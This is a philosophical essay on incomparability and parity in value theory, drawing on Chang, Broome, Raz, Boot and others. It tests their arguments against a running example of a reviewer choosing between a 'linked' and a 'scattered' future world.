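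Suppose Ann and Ben have well-being of (10, 9) in one situation and (9, 10) in another, with Ann's score first. Ann is better off in the first situation and Ben in the second, so the rule makes the two situations incomparable. If Ann's score in the second situation rises from 9 to 9.5, the situations are still incomparable. If it rises to 10, the second situation becomes (10, 10) and is better than the first.

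If nobody can compare Ann's well-being with Ben's, their scores are on separate scales, so the symmetry between (10, 9) and (9, 10) doesn't show that the two situations are equally good. We could multiply all of Ben's scores by 100 without changing any fact about him. The situations would then be (10, 900) and (9, 1,000), which are no longer symmetrical.

The rule also prevents an easy comparison with a very poor example. If Ann's score in the second situation falls to 0.1 and Ben's stays at 10, the situations remain incomparable, because Ben is still slightly better off in the second. This protects the case from the objection but also makes the case hard to accept. Most people would say that Ann's large loss matters more than Ben's small gain, but saying so means balancing one person's well-being against another's, and Chang offers the case only on the assumption that such balancing is impossible.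 In her *Introduction*, she had written that she did not believe in incomparable bearers of value.

If the reviewer compared the scored worlds without weights, she would treat closeness and freedom as the Pareto rule treats Ann and Ben. A grim version of the linked world that scored 5 for closeness and 1 for freedom would then be no worse than the scattered world, which scores 4 for closeness and 8 for freedom. If she judges the grim version clearly worse, she is trading one value against the other. The two original worlds might still be incomparable, as Boot would point out, but she could no longer explain this by saying that closeness and freedom never trade off.

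### What would make two futures incomparable?

If no covering consideration applies to both worlds, there is nothing to judge them both by, and Chang would call them noncomparable, not incomparable. That may be the case here, because shared feeling is a good that the scattered world doesn't have in any form.

She also has a way to find covering considerations that have no name. Suppose you can either spare yourself a small inconvenience or save a stranger from severe trauma. Saving the stranger is plainly better overall, although the two options may seem incomparable because one is better morally and the other is better for you. So there must be some consideration that includes both morality and self-interest.

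The reviewer can imagine a link that takes away all of people's privacy and only lets them sense a neighbour's mood, faintly, once a month. A world with this link is plainly a worse future than the scattered world at its best. So some covering consideration must include what is special about both the link and separate societies.

The test doesn't always succeed. Chang thinks it makes no sense to ask whether *War and Peace* is better overall than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms if only literary and sartorial merit count. Someone who tries to choose a friend's present this way has misunderstood the choice, and should probably ask what the friend would like. A reviewer who found no covering consideration for two futures would likewise have to ask what she was supposed to be deciding.

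Another suggestion is that people can judge each world only by its own inhabitants' standards. This resembles the claim of Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend that some statements in one scientific framework have no translation into another. Chang sets aside the corresponding idea about ways of life because she is asking, as the reviewer is, whether *we* can evaluate the options from within our own way of life.

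Raz's account of friendship makes the suggestion more plausible. People in the linked world might react to an offer to buy their link as friends react to the billionaire, and might consider anyone who would name a price incapable of living linked. People in the scattered world need not agree. But two groups with different standards will often just rank the worlds in opposite orders, and this disagreement leads to incomparability only if nobody can judge between their standards.

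The scattered world is hard for this view to handle because its societies don't share one set of standards. If only the inhabitants' own standards count, there may be no standard for judging the scattered world as a whole. A reviewer who can judge it as a whole must be using standards that some of its societies reject, and she could apply the same standards to the linked world.

The view would also prevent her from condemning a world whose people had learned to enjoy cruelty. Parfit (1991) resisted a similar conclusion in a dispute over how to read Berlin. The political philosopher John Gray had claimed that incommensurability rules out progress or decline from one tradition to another, and Parfit answered that this was not Berlin's thesis. Great figures from different traditions may have reached the same high level and be better than lesser figures, even though there is no exact ranking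 among them. Similarly, the reviewer may be unable to rank two good worlds and still know that both are better than the cruel one.

Neither suggestion gives her a good reason to think the linked and scattered worlds are incomparable. The worlds may still be incomparable if, as Boot's reply allows, closeness and freedom trade off only when the difference in one is much larger than the difference in the other.

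### Choosing what is not worse

A person can still choose between two incomparable options. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice, optimisation and maximisation. Optimisation requires an option at least as good as every alternative, while maximisation requires only that no alternative be better.

Suppose the planner offers the linked world, the linked world with a better health service, and the scattered world. The reviewer believes the scattered world is incomparable with both versions of the linked one. Under optimisation she cannot justify choosing any of the three, because none is at least as good as both of the others. Sen's rule excludes the original linked world, which is worse than the improved version, and permits either of the remaining two. Under this rule, it is still a mistake to choose an option when a better one is available. However,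 a person who follows the rule through a series of offers may end up worse off than when she started. Raz similarly held that reason narrows the choice to the eligible options, and that the will then picks one.

Chang objects that "not worse" is only a negative fact and so cannot justify a choice. It can be true even when the comparison makes no sense. For example, the number four doesn't taste worse than a dream. On her view, which she calls comparativism, only a positive relation between the options can justify a choice, and she argues that any plausible theory of practical reason must have this form.

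Her *Introduction* supports this with an example. Suppose you go out to dinner instead of marking papers because dinner will be fun. That reason doesn't justify going if dinner will be mildly amusing and the papers hilarious. Chang concludes that a reason for choosing an option gets its justifying force from how the option compares with the alternatives. But the example shows only that a reason may fail to justify a choice when an alternative is better, and Sen's rule already forbids that choice. It doesn't show that a reason also fails when no alternative is better and the options are incomparable.

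Her piano competition example strengthens the objection. If Anastice and Beatrice are incomparable in musical talent, a judge who gives Anastice the prize can truthfully tell Beatrice that she was not better. But Anastice was not better either, so Beatrice can fairly ask why she lost. Likewise, a reviewer who approves the linked world under Sen's rule may have done nothing irrational, but she cannot give people who wanted the scattered world a reason for rejecting it that is based on the value of the two futures.

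Boot accepts that we can rationally choose either of two incomparable options, but he calls the choice incompletely justified because the reasons for it don't outweigh the reasons for the other option. Chang hopes to avoid the problem by showing that many hard choices are between options on a par, which are comparable. Boot replies that this wouldn't help, since neither of two options on a par is better. If he is right, a reviewer who learned that the linked and scattered worlds were on a par could still choose either one, but still couldn't fully justify the choice to people who wanted the other.

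## Parity: comparable, but neither better nor equal

Chang agrees with Raz that some pairs of options are such that neither is better and they are not equally good, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. The small-improvement argument rules out all three relations for some pairs. She then uses the chaining argument to try to show that some of those pairs are comparable anyway, and argues that vagueness doesn't explain these cases. If all three arguments succeed, a fourth relation must hold between such pairs, which she calls parity.

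### From a bad sculptor to Michelangelo

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative either. Talentlessi, the very bad sculptor, is easy to compare with Mozart, because Mozart was far more creative. Now imagine a sculptor who is slightly better than Talentlessi in one respect, such as originality, and otherwise the same. Imagine another who is slightly better again, and so on until the series reaches Michelangelo. Chang holds that a small change in a single respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. In steps, the argument runs:

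1. None of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi.
3. A series of small changes, each in one respect, leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is also comparable with the next.
5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

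Chang's argument relies on the claim about small changes. It would be much shorter if comparability were transitive, because Mozart and Michelangelo are each comparable with Talentlessi and would therefore be comparable with each other. But comparability is not always transitive. Under the Pareto rule, Ann and Ben's situations, (10, 9) and (9, 10), are each comparable with (10, 10), which is better than both, but they are incomparable with each other.

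Chang defends that claim by arguing that if it were false, a slight change to a career in hang gliding would have to remove whatever difference in value there was between it and a career in corporate law, which she finds hard to believe. This follows because she thinks that only incomparable things have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero.

She restricts the claim to cases where people can trade one respect off against another, as they do when they weigh a salary against a pleasant workplace. The Pareto rule forbids such trades, which is why raising Ann's score by a single point could make an incomparable pair comparable.

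The claim also doesn't apply if a small change brings in a new value. Chang imagines a lawyer whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000, which she gives as the median American income at the time, to $515,600, the average for the richest 1 percent of households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, and this may itself affect how good the career is. The best-paid version might then be better than a career in hang gliding, but we couldn't conclude that the $82,000 version is comparable with hang gliding.

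Chang suggests two ways around this problem. One is to give the earlier careers in the series a small or inferior amount of the new value. The other is to improve one career while making its rival worse, so that neither has to change as much. In any case, she needs only one pair for which the argument works, and she thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are one.

Chang's argument is less suited to unfamiliar futures. A reviewer could start with a feeble link that lets people sense a neighbour's mood once a month. That future is plainly worse than the scattered world at its best. She could then strengthen the link a little at a time until she reaches the linked world. But at some strength people might gain a kind of intimacy that no weaker link provides, or begin to lose track of whose wishes are whose. The stranger the future, the more likely small steps towards it are to introduce something new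 that matters. So the reviewer could accept Chang's argument about the artists and still doubt that it works for the two worlds.

### Is "comparable" like "rich"?

Chang's chaining argument looks a lot like the heap paradox. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares it with an argument that nobody is rich: someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. That argument fails because "rich" is vague, and Elson suspects that the vagueness of "comparable" undermines Chang's argument in the same way.

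Chang anticipates this objection and replies that some good arguments have the same form. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number reached in this way is a natural number. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, because it doesn't seem to come in degrees. Two things can't be slightly comparable in the way that one thing can be slightly better than another. She isn't sure that this settles the matter, so she relies mainly on arguments that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

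Elson accepts those arguments for the sake of discussion and says they miss the point. Mozart and Michelangelo might be a clear case of incomparability while other sculptors in the series are borderline. Similarly, a millionaire is clearly rich even though no exact sum separates the rich from everyone else. If the boundary of "comparable with Mozart" is blurred, the claim about small changes will seem obviously true, just as it seems obvious that one pound can't make anyone rich. Its plausibility is therefore poor evidence for it.

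Elson argues that someone who believes Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable must think the boundary between sculptors who are comparable with Mozart and those who are not is either blurred or sharp. If it is blurred, Chang's argument is probably a heap argument. If it is sharp, at some point one small improvement makes a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, contrary to Chang's claim about small changes. She would have to defend that claim before using it against someone who believes in a sharp boundary, and a successful defence would refute that view without the rest of the chain.

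Elson doesn't claim to have shown that parity is impossible, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a heap argument. A millionaire is obviously rich, so we know that the argument about riches fails. To show that Chang's argument fails in the same way, he would have to know that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, which is the point in dispute.

### Other doubts about small changes

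Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also raises a concern about Chang's step from the failure of the three usual relations to comparability. One can doubt this step without appealing to vagueness, because anyone who believes in parity must also think that a small change sometimes alters which relation holds between two items. Sculptors near the bottom of the series are worse than Mozart, while Michelangelo, at the top, is on a par with him. If the boundaries are sharp, one small improvement takes a sculptor from being worse than Mozart to being on a par with him.

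The scored worlds have a boundary like this. If the reviewer subtracts 1.4 from both of the linked world's scores, it scores lower overall than the scattered world at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. If she subtracts only 1.2, it scores higher at the upper end of the range. Someone who believes in parity and someone who believes in incomparability can agree about all these numbers and disagree only about whether the linked world, once it stops being worse, is on a par with the scattered world or incomparable with it. Chang thinks that becoming incomparable would be too big a change for such a small cause. But this is convincing only if one already accepts her picture of incomparability, in which the difference in value vanishes.

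Boot argues that the small steps do change something important. At the bottom of the series, he thinks, the poor option may have a real advantage, so that ranking it takes some weighing, but reason still requires people to choose its rival. By the top, reason permits them to choose either option, although the two aren't equally good. Raz and others take this as a sign of incomparability. Boot concludes that Chang cannot assume that comparability survives every step unless she assumes that Raz and the others are wrong.

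He admits that Chang could make the same complaint about her opponents, and says he only wants to show that her argument fails. I think he and Elson show that it is not a proof. People who believe in incomparability still have to explain why a reviewer who can weigh closeness against freedom when the link is feeble can't do so at all when the link is strong. They could answer that she can only make very rough judgments, which work when one advantage is much larger than the other. But many people would call rough weighing a kind of comparison, and that is close to what Chang means by parity.

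### A difference that favours neither side

Suppose the linked and scattered worlds are on a par. One reviewer, Ines, says the linked world is better, and the other, Omar, says the scattered world is. Philosophers have given several accounts of parity, which differ on whether Ines and Omar are mistaken.

Griffin and Parfit had already suggested that some things are only roughly equal. In Parfit's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. One poet is slightly better than the other. Even if the weaker poet is neither better nor worse than the novelist, the stronger one need not be better than the novelist. Parfit insisted that neither vague words nor ignorance of the facts caused this imprecision. Chang thinks Parfit's view only makes the usual three relations rougher, whereas parity is a separate relation.

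Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains parity by distinguishing the size of a difference in value from its direction. A bowl of lemon sorbet tastes better than a saucer of mud, so the difference between them favours the sorbet. The difference in taste between a bowl of sorbet and itself is zero. Sorbet and apple pie are both delicious, but sorbet is tart and refreshing while pie is sweet and comforting. Chang thinks the difference between them is larger than zero but favours neither.

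Chang also offers a rough test for parity. Two things are on a par if they are very different in quality but "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is worse than a generous slice of pie because it falls outside the pie's neighbourhood, but a proper bowl of sorbet falls inside it. She admits that the neighbourhoods are hard to draw. A teacher may give a B to both an original but badly developed essay and a competent summary of the lectures, though one may still be better than the other. If so, the B range is too large a neighbourhood, and the teacher needs finer grades.

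On this account, if the sorbet is on a par with the pie, the pie is on a par with the sorbet, whereas "better" holds in only one direction. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Like "neither is better", parity isn't transitive.

It is less clear what the two items differ in. A difference can have a size without favouring one side, as when two towns are fifty miles apart. But if the towns differ in how far north they are, one must be further north. A difference in how good two desserts are would likewise seem to favour one of them. Chang answers that value has quality as well as quantity, and that the two together determine the difference. She then has to explain how a difference in quality can have a size, and why it counts as a difference in value when it makes neither dessert better.

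If Chang is right, Ines and Omar are both mistaken, because each says that one world is better when neither is. A third reviewer who said that the worlds are on a par would be right. Ines and Omar aren't merely expressing different tastes, because each can offer arguments about how much closeness or freedom matters.

### Two permissible preferences

Joshua Gert wanted to explain the same cases in terms of mistakes in choice. According to Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), Gert proposed that one thing is better than another if it would be a mistake not to choose it. In cases of parity it isn't a mistake to choose either option, and this may remain true after one of them is slightly improved.

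Gert also represented the value of each thing by a range of numbers. Under his range rule, one thing is better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. With weights from 0.4 to 0.7, the linked world's total ranges from 5.0 to 6.5 and the scattered world's from 5.2 to 6.4. The ranges overlap, so neither world is better, as Gert intended. But the improved linked world's range is 5.2 to 6.7, which overlaps with the original's, so the rule implies that improving only the health service doesn't make the linked world better. Chang rejects the rule because it breaks basic requirements on comparisons.

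Rabinowicz (2007), in *Modeling parity and incomparability*, starts from Gert's idea that judging value means judging which preferences people ought to have. On his account, X is better than Y if reason requires preferring X. This avoids the problem with overlapping ranges. If every permissible weighting puts the improved linked world 0.2 ahead of the original, reason requires the reviewer to prefer it, even though its total at one weight is lower than the original's total at another.

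This account also allows for more than four relations between X and Y. A person can prefer X, prefer Y, be indifferent, or have none of these attitudes. Any combination of one or more of these four responses may be rationally permissible, which gives 2⁴ − 1, or 15, possible relations. X and Y are on a par in the four combinations that include both preferring X and preferring Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rabinowicz regards the 15 only as logical possibilities, and other considerations may rule some of them out.

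Chang objects, among other things, that Gert's version also fits incomparable options, since choosing either of them needn't be a mistake and slightly improving one needn't change this. Rabinowicz can answer by reserving "incomparable" for pairs where reason permits neither a preference nor indifference. Chang also denies that such definitions show parity to be less basic than the usual relations. Physicists can define every colour by wavelengths of light, but this doesn't make red less of a colour than blue. Johan Gustafsson argued against Rabinowicz that if Chang's argument shows that there is a fourth relation of value, a similar argument about preferences should show that there is a fourth kind of preference.

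On Gert's and Rabinowicz's account, Ines may prefer the linked world and Omar the scattered one, and neither is mistaken unless they claim that everyone ought to share their preference. This is an attractive way to describe many disagreements about how to live. But the two reviewers would learn from it only that both preferences are acceptable, and they would still have to jointly approve one world.

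### Can the usual three relations define parity?

The philosopher Erik Carlson argued in 2010 that people can accept parity and keep trichotomy, because "better", "worse" and "equally good" are enough to define parity. The simplest definition would be that two things are on a par if they are comparable but none of the three relations holds. But this definition relies on the word "comparable", so someone who doubts that such things are comparable will learn little from it. Requiring that something else be better than both is not enough either. Ann and Ben's situation of (10, 10) is better than both (10, 9) and (9, 10), yet the Pareto rule makes those two incomparable. A useful definition has to separate parity from incomparability, and Carlson offered a formal one.

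Chang had considered simpler definitions of this kind in her 2005 article. She allows that, if there were no incomparability, one could define "on a par" as "not better, not worse and not equally good". But one could equally well define "better" as "not worse, not equally good and not on a par". Both definitions might pick out the right pairs without explaining what the relation is, just as ruling out blue, green, orange and so on might pick out red things without explaining what red is.

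A definition in terms of the three relations would imply that Ines and Omar are each wrong to call their own favourite better, as they are on Chang's account. It would not settle whether their opposite preferences are reasonable. To defend a choice using the definition, either reviewer would also need a theory of how preferences should follow value.

### Commit or drift

Chang matches each value relation with a way of choosing. If two options are equally good, a person can *pick* either one, and can rationally do so by tossing a coin. If they are incomparable, the person can only *plump* for one, which Chang regards as outside the scope of reason. She thinks parity calls for a different way of choosing from either of these.

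| How A and B relate | What the difference favours | Size of the difference | How to choose, for Chang |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | A | More than zero | Choose A |
| Equally good | Neither | Zero | Pick either |
| On a par | Neither | More than zero | Commit or drift |
| Incomparable | There is no difference | There is no difference | Plump for either |

Most reasons come from facts that are independent of our will. Chang calls these given reasons, and holds that when they are on a par, a person can create a new reason by committing to an option. Someone choosing between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement was already a given reason to choose philosophy, and her commitment makes it an additional reason. She may then have more reason to become a philosopher. Another person in the same position could commit to the security of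 a legal career and have more reason to become a lawyer.

A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it, and the person who made it can drop it a moment later if she loses her nerve. Given reasons limit which reasons she can create by committing, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it.

People may also drift, by taking the easiest path or the one that will please their parents, without committing to any feature of it. Chang thinks drifting is rational, since neither option is worse, and says that law schools are full of drifters. But she thinks drifters miss something, because commitments make people the particular agents they are. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she said that drifting "would be a shame".

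Chang's theory resembles Raz's, which she criticises. Raz thought that when a pear and a banana are incomparable, a person who wants the pear can rationally choose it for that reason. Chang objects that if this desire matters, it should already have counted in the comparison, so Raz counts it twice. If it doesn't matter, bringing it in later changes the question. A commitment is supposed to avoid this problem by creating a new reason. Boot is not persuaded that this makes the choice less arbitrary. The given reasons don't favour committing to one option over the other, so the decision still depends on the will, as it did for Raz.

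Chang can reply that this is what makes the choice the person's own. That is a good answer for someone choosing her own career, but it is less convincing for a reviewer whose commitment to closeness chooses the linked world for everybody, because the people who have to live there never made that commitment.

### When a commitment is not enough

Commitments can also help someone avoid ending up with a worse option than one she turned down. Suppose the reviewer chooses the scattered world over the improved linked world. The planner then offers to replace the scattered world with the original linked world, which is also on a par with it, and she accepts. Neither choice seems irrational by itself, but she has ended up with the original linked world after turning down the improved one. Chang argued in 2005 that when options are on a par, a person may choose only in ways that are consistent with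 her earlier choices. Her later theory adds that a commitment to the scattered world gives the reviewer a new reason to keep it. Boot points out that someone choosing between incomparable options also has to take earlier choices into account, so this requirement isn't unique to parity.

John Broome, who thinks hard comparisons are only vague ones, grants that a decision can sometimes create value, but he doubts that it always does. If the reviewer's decision creates none, the comparison is as hard afterwards as before. Broome gives a different reason why she should keep to her choice. By choosing the scattered world over the improved linked world, she has also chosen it over every worse version of the linked world. She may still change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier decision. Endorsing both decisions at once would be puzzling.

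The small-improvement test also suggests that a commitment may leave the comparison hard, because a new reason that makes only a small difference may be no more decisive than the better health service was. In the scored example, the linked world's total has to rise by more than 1.4 before it scores higher at every weight. If the reviewer's commitment to closeness adds only 0.2, the worlds are still on a par. Chang says only that people *may* have most reason to choose one option after committing. She could answer that a commitment settles a choice without adding to a score, but she would then have to explain why an equally real reason, such as better health care, can't do the same.

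### Tossing a coin for dessert, and for the world

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that AI systems should recognise hard choices. She claims that choosing arbitrarily, for example by tossing a coin, is always "intrinsically permissible" under uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never between options on a par. "Intrinsically" means on the basis of how the options relate to each other, leaving aside outside considerations such as saving time.

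Chang's reasons differ from case to case. She compares choosing under uncertainty to choosing between two black boxes. Rational choice does not apply to incomparable options, so picking at random is as good as any other way of choosing. If the difficulty comes from a vague word, people may make it precise however they like. In her earlier example of this, Jack is sorting people into "bald" and "not bald", and Herbert is a borderline case. Jack can toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other group, they have nothing to argue about. But if Jack says Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill says he wasn't, they have a real disagreement, and a coin toss would not resolve it.

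This is plausible as a point about judgments, since flipping a coin can't show who was more creative. But it doesn't follow that a coin can't be used to decide what to *do* once the judgment is complete. If Jack and Jill both conclude that the two artists were on a par, and they flip a coin to decide whether to give away a ticket to a concert or one to an exhibition, they aren't using the coin in place of an argument.

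Chang applies her theory to trivial choices too, including hairstyles and toaster ovens, so dessert is a good test. The Cherwell interviewer, asked to choose between chocolate pudding and strawberry ice cream, agreed with her that tossing a coin didn't seem right, though others may feel differently. The Uehiro Centre's *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) describes tossing a coin as a last resort when reasons truly run out, but notes that, if Chang is right, people who do this miss a chance to commit to a particular kind of value.

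Missing that chance hardly seems irrational when the choice is between pudding and ice cream. A diner who tosses a coin saves time, which Chang would allow as an outside reason. But suppose he is in no hurry and simply enjoys leaving it to chance. He still gets a dessert no worse than the other, and it is hard to say what he has done wrong. It is harder still because Chang allows people to drift, for instance by taking whatever haircut the salon is offering that day, and a coin seems no worse a guide than the salon. She might reply that a drifter still chooses the haircut, whereas someone who tosses a coin treats the two options as interchangeable. But the diner may know exactly how the desserts differ and be happy with either.

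Her prohibition sounds much more plausible for the choice of a world. Most people would be appalled if the reviewer tossed a coin between the linked and scattered worlds. But they would be just as appalled if she tossed it because she didn't know which was better, and often with good reason. She knows something about both worlds. The reviewer who thought every weight in the range equally likely had a reason to choose the scattered world, because its expected total was slightly higher. Even if the expected totals were equal, she might be able to find out more before deciding.

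Tossing a coin would be no more acceptable to settle whether people born with the link can consent to it, although "consent" is vague in their case. Chang could explain these reactions by considerations outside the comparison, such as what the reviewer owes the people whose lives she is deciding. But those considerations apply equally if the worlds are on a par, so people's horror at the coin toss doesn't show that parity itself forbids it.

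## Are hard comparisons only vague ones?

John Broome thinks we can explain hard comparisons without parity or incomparability. On his view, "better than" is vague, and hard comparisons are its borderline cases. Chang argues against this view in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, but says most philosophers writing on the subject hold some version of it. Broome restated his case in 2022 in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume.

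### Comparing colours for redness

Broome starts with a comparison that doesn't involve value, between a reddish orange and a range of colours that runs from pure red at the top to bluish purple at the bottom. Colours near the top are definitely redder than the orange, colours near the bottom definitely aren't, and some in between are borderline cases.

The orange is definitely redder than the purples and definitely not redder than pure red, and again there are borderline cases in between. The two borderline zones may coincide, partly overlap, or have a gap between them. A colour in that gap would definitely be neither redder than the orange, nor less red, nor equally red.

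Broome calls two things incommensurate if neither is definitely redder (or better, or taller) than the other and they are not definitely equal. If this is only because the comparison is borderline, the incommensurateness is soft. If all three relations definitely fail, as they do for colours in the space between the zones, it is hard. A comparison that the reviewer finds very difficult may still be soft. Incomparability and parity both require hard incommensurateness, and Broome argues that "better" has only the soft kind.

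The colours don't settle which kind exists. Chang suggests that an orangey red and a purply red might be on a par in redness, though she calls this controversial.

### The collapsing principle

In the 1990s Broome proposed the collapsing principle, which seemed to exclude hard incommensurateness. It says that if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. Broome meant it to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "taller". The principle is appealing because if we can rule out that A is better but can't rule out that B is, B seems to be ahead, and that seems enough to make it better.

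In *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Elson explains how the rule works against parity and incomparability. Someone might compare a job in philosophy with a series of banking jobs that differ only in salary. The philosophy job is clearly better than the banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than the one that pays $1 million. If the banking jobs in some range between these are neither better nor worse than the philosophy job, nor equally good, the upper edge of that range is presumably blurred. For some banking job, it will then be unclear whether it is still in the range or already better than the philosophy job.

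It is false that the philosophy job is better than this banking job, whether the banking job is inside the range or above it. But it isn't false that the banking job is better. By the collapsing principle, the banking job is definitely better, so it was not a borderline case. Since this applies to every job on the edge, the range must end at an exact salary. Broome finds exact edges implausible and concludes that there is no such range. If "better" is merely vague, he can avoid the problem by treating each job in the middle as borderline in both directions, so that the principle never applies.

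In Elson's counterexample, a traveller prefers large countries to small ones but doesn't care how large they are. Russia is much bigger than the United States, but to him both are just large. China, France and Ireland are equally attractive to him in every other way. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline.

Ireland is definitely not a better destination for him than France. France is better than Ireland if it counts as large, and exactly as good if it doesn't, so it isn't false that France is better. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which is true only if France is definitely large. But France is also definitely not better than China, and it isn't false that China is better than France. The principle therefore implies that China is definitely better, which is true only if France is definitely not large.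 So the principle leads to a contradiction from the harmless assumption that France is borderline large.

Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle has this consequence, though he thinks the principle is implausible anyway. Broome agrees with Elson. If France is only borderline large, then on some sharpening of "large" it isn't large and it ties with Ireland. So France can't be definitely better than Ireland, though the principle implies that it is.

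Broome now accepts that the collapsing principle is not always true. He still finds it attractive and thinks it may hold in common cases, where it would be some evidence against hard incommensurateness. He calls the traveller's preference highly contrived, because size matters to the traveller at only one threshold. He adds that the example contains no hard incommensurateness, since any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is definitely as good as France. Carlson, followed by Andersson and Herlitz, found a weaker principle that the example does not refute. It says only that B is definitely either better than A or equally good, and it also rules out hard incommensurateness. Broome sees no reason to believe the weaker principle once the original has failed.

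The traveller's preference may be less unusual than Broome suggests. Suppose the reviewer thinks that linking people wrongs them unless they consent, and that nothing short of consent makes any difference. She compares two worlds that differ only in how people came to be linked. In the first, it is borderline whether they consented. In the second, officials forced the link on them. The first world is definitely not worse, but it is better only if borderline consent counts as consent. The collapsing principle implies that it is definitely better. That is right if coming close to consent has some value, but wrong if consent matters only at a threshold, as many people think it does. So the reviewer would have to know whether her values have such thresholds before she could rely on the principle.

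### Degrees of being better

Broome now relies more on an argument from gradation. As we move up the range from purple to red, each colour is redder than the last and seems to come steadily closer to being redder than the orange. Vagueness explains this, because a colour higher in the borderline zone is redder than the orange on every sharpening on which a lower colour is, and on some others too.

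In a zone of hard incommensurateness, by contrast, every colour is definitely neither redder nor less red than the orange. The steady progress would stop at the bottom of this zone and resume at the top. Broome finds such an interruption odd but calls the evidence inconclusive, because someone might explain the gradation another way.

For the reviewer, gradation would mean that each improvement to the linked world brings it closer to being definitely better than the scattered world. If every weight on closeness from 0.4 to 0.7 is a sharpening, the original linked world is better on about 48% of the range. Adding the better health service raises this to about 56%, and adding a full point to both of the linked world's scores raises it to about 85%. None of the three versions is definitely better, because none is better across the whole range.

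Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, get the same gradation without vagueness by considering what proportion of the permissible rankings place one thing above another. If nearly all of them do, the first thing is "almost better" than the second. For example, Einstein and Bach may be far from comparable as geniuses, but Einstein is easier to rank above Chopin, easier still to rank above Schumann, and simply greater than Salieri. The reviewer could therefore read the 85% as the share of permissible weights, rather than of sharpenings, on which the linked world is better.

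Hájek and Rabinowicz admit that someone who thinks hard comparisons are vague could use their model too, and they don't claim to settle which interpretation is right. They developed it to resist the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the idea a step forward but argue that it can avoid that conclusion only with serious drawbacks. Even if Arrhenius and Stefánsson are right, the model shows that gradation doesn't require vagueness, which greatly weakens Broome's argument about colours.

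Chang also doubts that options always form the smooth series Broome needs, since a small change may introduce a new value or make the parts of a career fit together less well. Her own chaining argument requires only one such series, but Broome means his conclusion to cover every hard comparison.

### Sartre's student

Broome's best argument is about what people ought to do. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French forces. In Broome's version, the student chooses to stay on the first day, when he could leave by a reasonably safe route. By the next day that route has closed, and he chooses to leave by a more dangerous one.

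If neither way of leaving is definitely better or worse than staying, the student never picks an option that is definitely worse than the alternative he is offered. Yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have had the safe one. If he had been offered all three options at once, he clearly should not have chosen the dangerous route. Broome asks whether he did anything wrong, and if so, when.

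Broome assumes that the value of the options determines what the student ought to do, where value includes everything that matters, such as national honour and duty to a parent. On this assumption, choosing one of two options is wrong only if the other is better.

If "better" is vague, each way of making it precise (each "sharpening") ranks all three options, and every sharpening ranks the safe route above the dangerous one. On sharpenings where the safe route is better than staying, the student was wrong to stay on the first day. On the others, staying is at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one, so he was wrong to leave on the second day. On every sharpening he chose wrongly at least once, so it is definitely true that he did, though it may be indeterminate on which day.

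The reviewer is in the same position when she chooses the scattered world over the improved linked world and later swaps the scattered world for the original linked world. You can see her mistake by looking at her totals.

| Weight on closeness | Improved linked world | Scattered world | Original linked world | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | Giving up the scattered world |
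| 0.55 | 5.95 | 5.8 | 5.75 | Both |
| 0.7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.5 | Turning down the improved linked world |

She can't escape blame by using a weight of 0.4 for one decision and 0.7 for the other, because no single precise meaning of "better" supports both decisions.

Gradation also lets Broome say that one choice was more wrong than the other. If the safe route was nearly definitely better than staying, most of the fault lies in having stayed. The student may then reasonably take the dangerous route to correct his mistake as well as he can.

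Elson argues, in unpublished work that Broome discusses, that a student who stayed on the first day must not leave on the second, because leaving guarantees that he will have done something wrong. Broome answers with a case in which the safe route and the dangerous route are both definitely better than staying. The student ought not to have stayed, but once the safe route has closed, he clearly ought to take the dangerous one. So he doesn't always have to stick to an earlier decision, even if abandoning it makes his choices inconsistent.

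### Can the rival views explain the student's mistake?

If the incommensurateness is hard, staying is definitely not worse than leaving by the safe route, and leaving by the dangerous route is definitely not worse than staying, so both choices are definitely permissible. Broome considers three explanations of what protects the student from the bad result and finds them all too weak.

Broome himself once proposed the simplest answer. On this view, the student does nothing wrong, but by staying he forms an intention to remain with his mother, and intentions tend to last. Broome later added that it is irrational to drop an intention without thinking about it. But the student can think about it, change his mind and leave, and then neither the intention nor this requirement protects him.

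Chang's theory of commitment offers another explanation. If the student commits to his mother, that commitment may give him enough reason to stay on both days. But he may drift instead, or commit and still find the choice hard.

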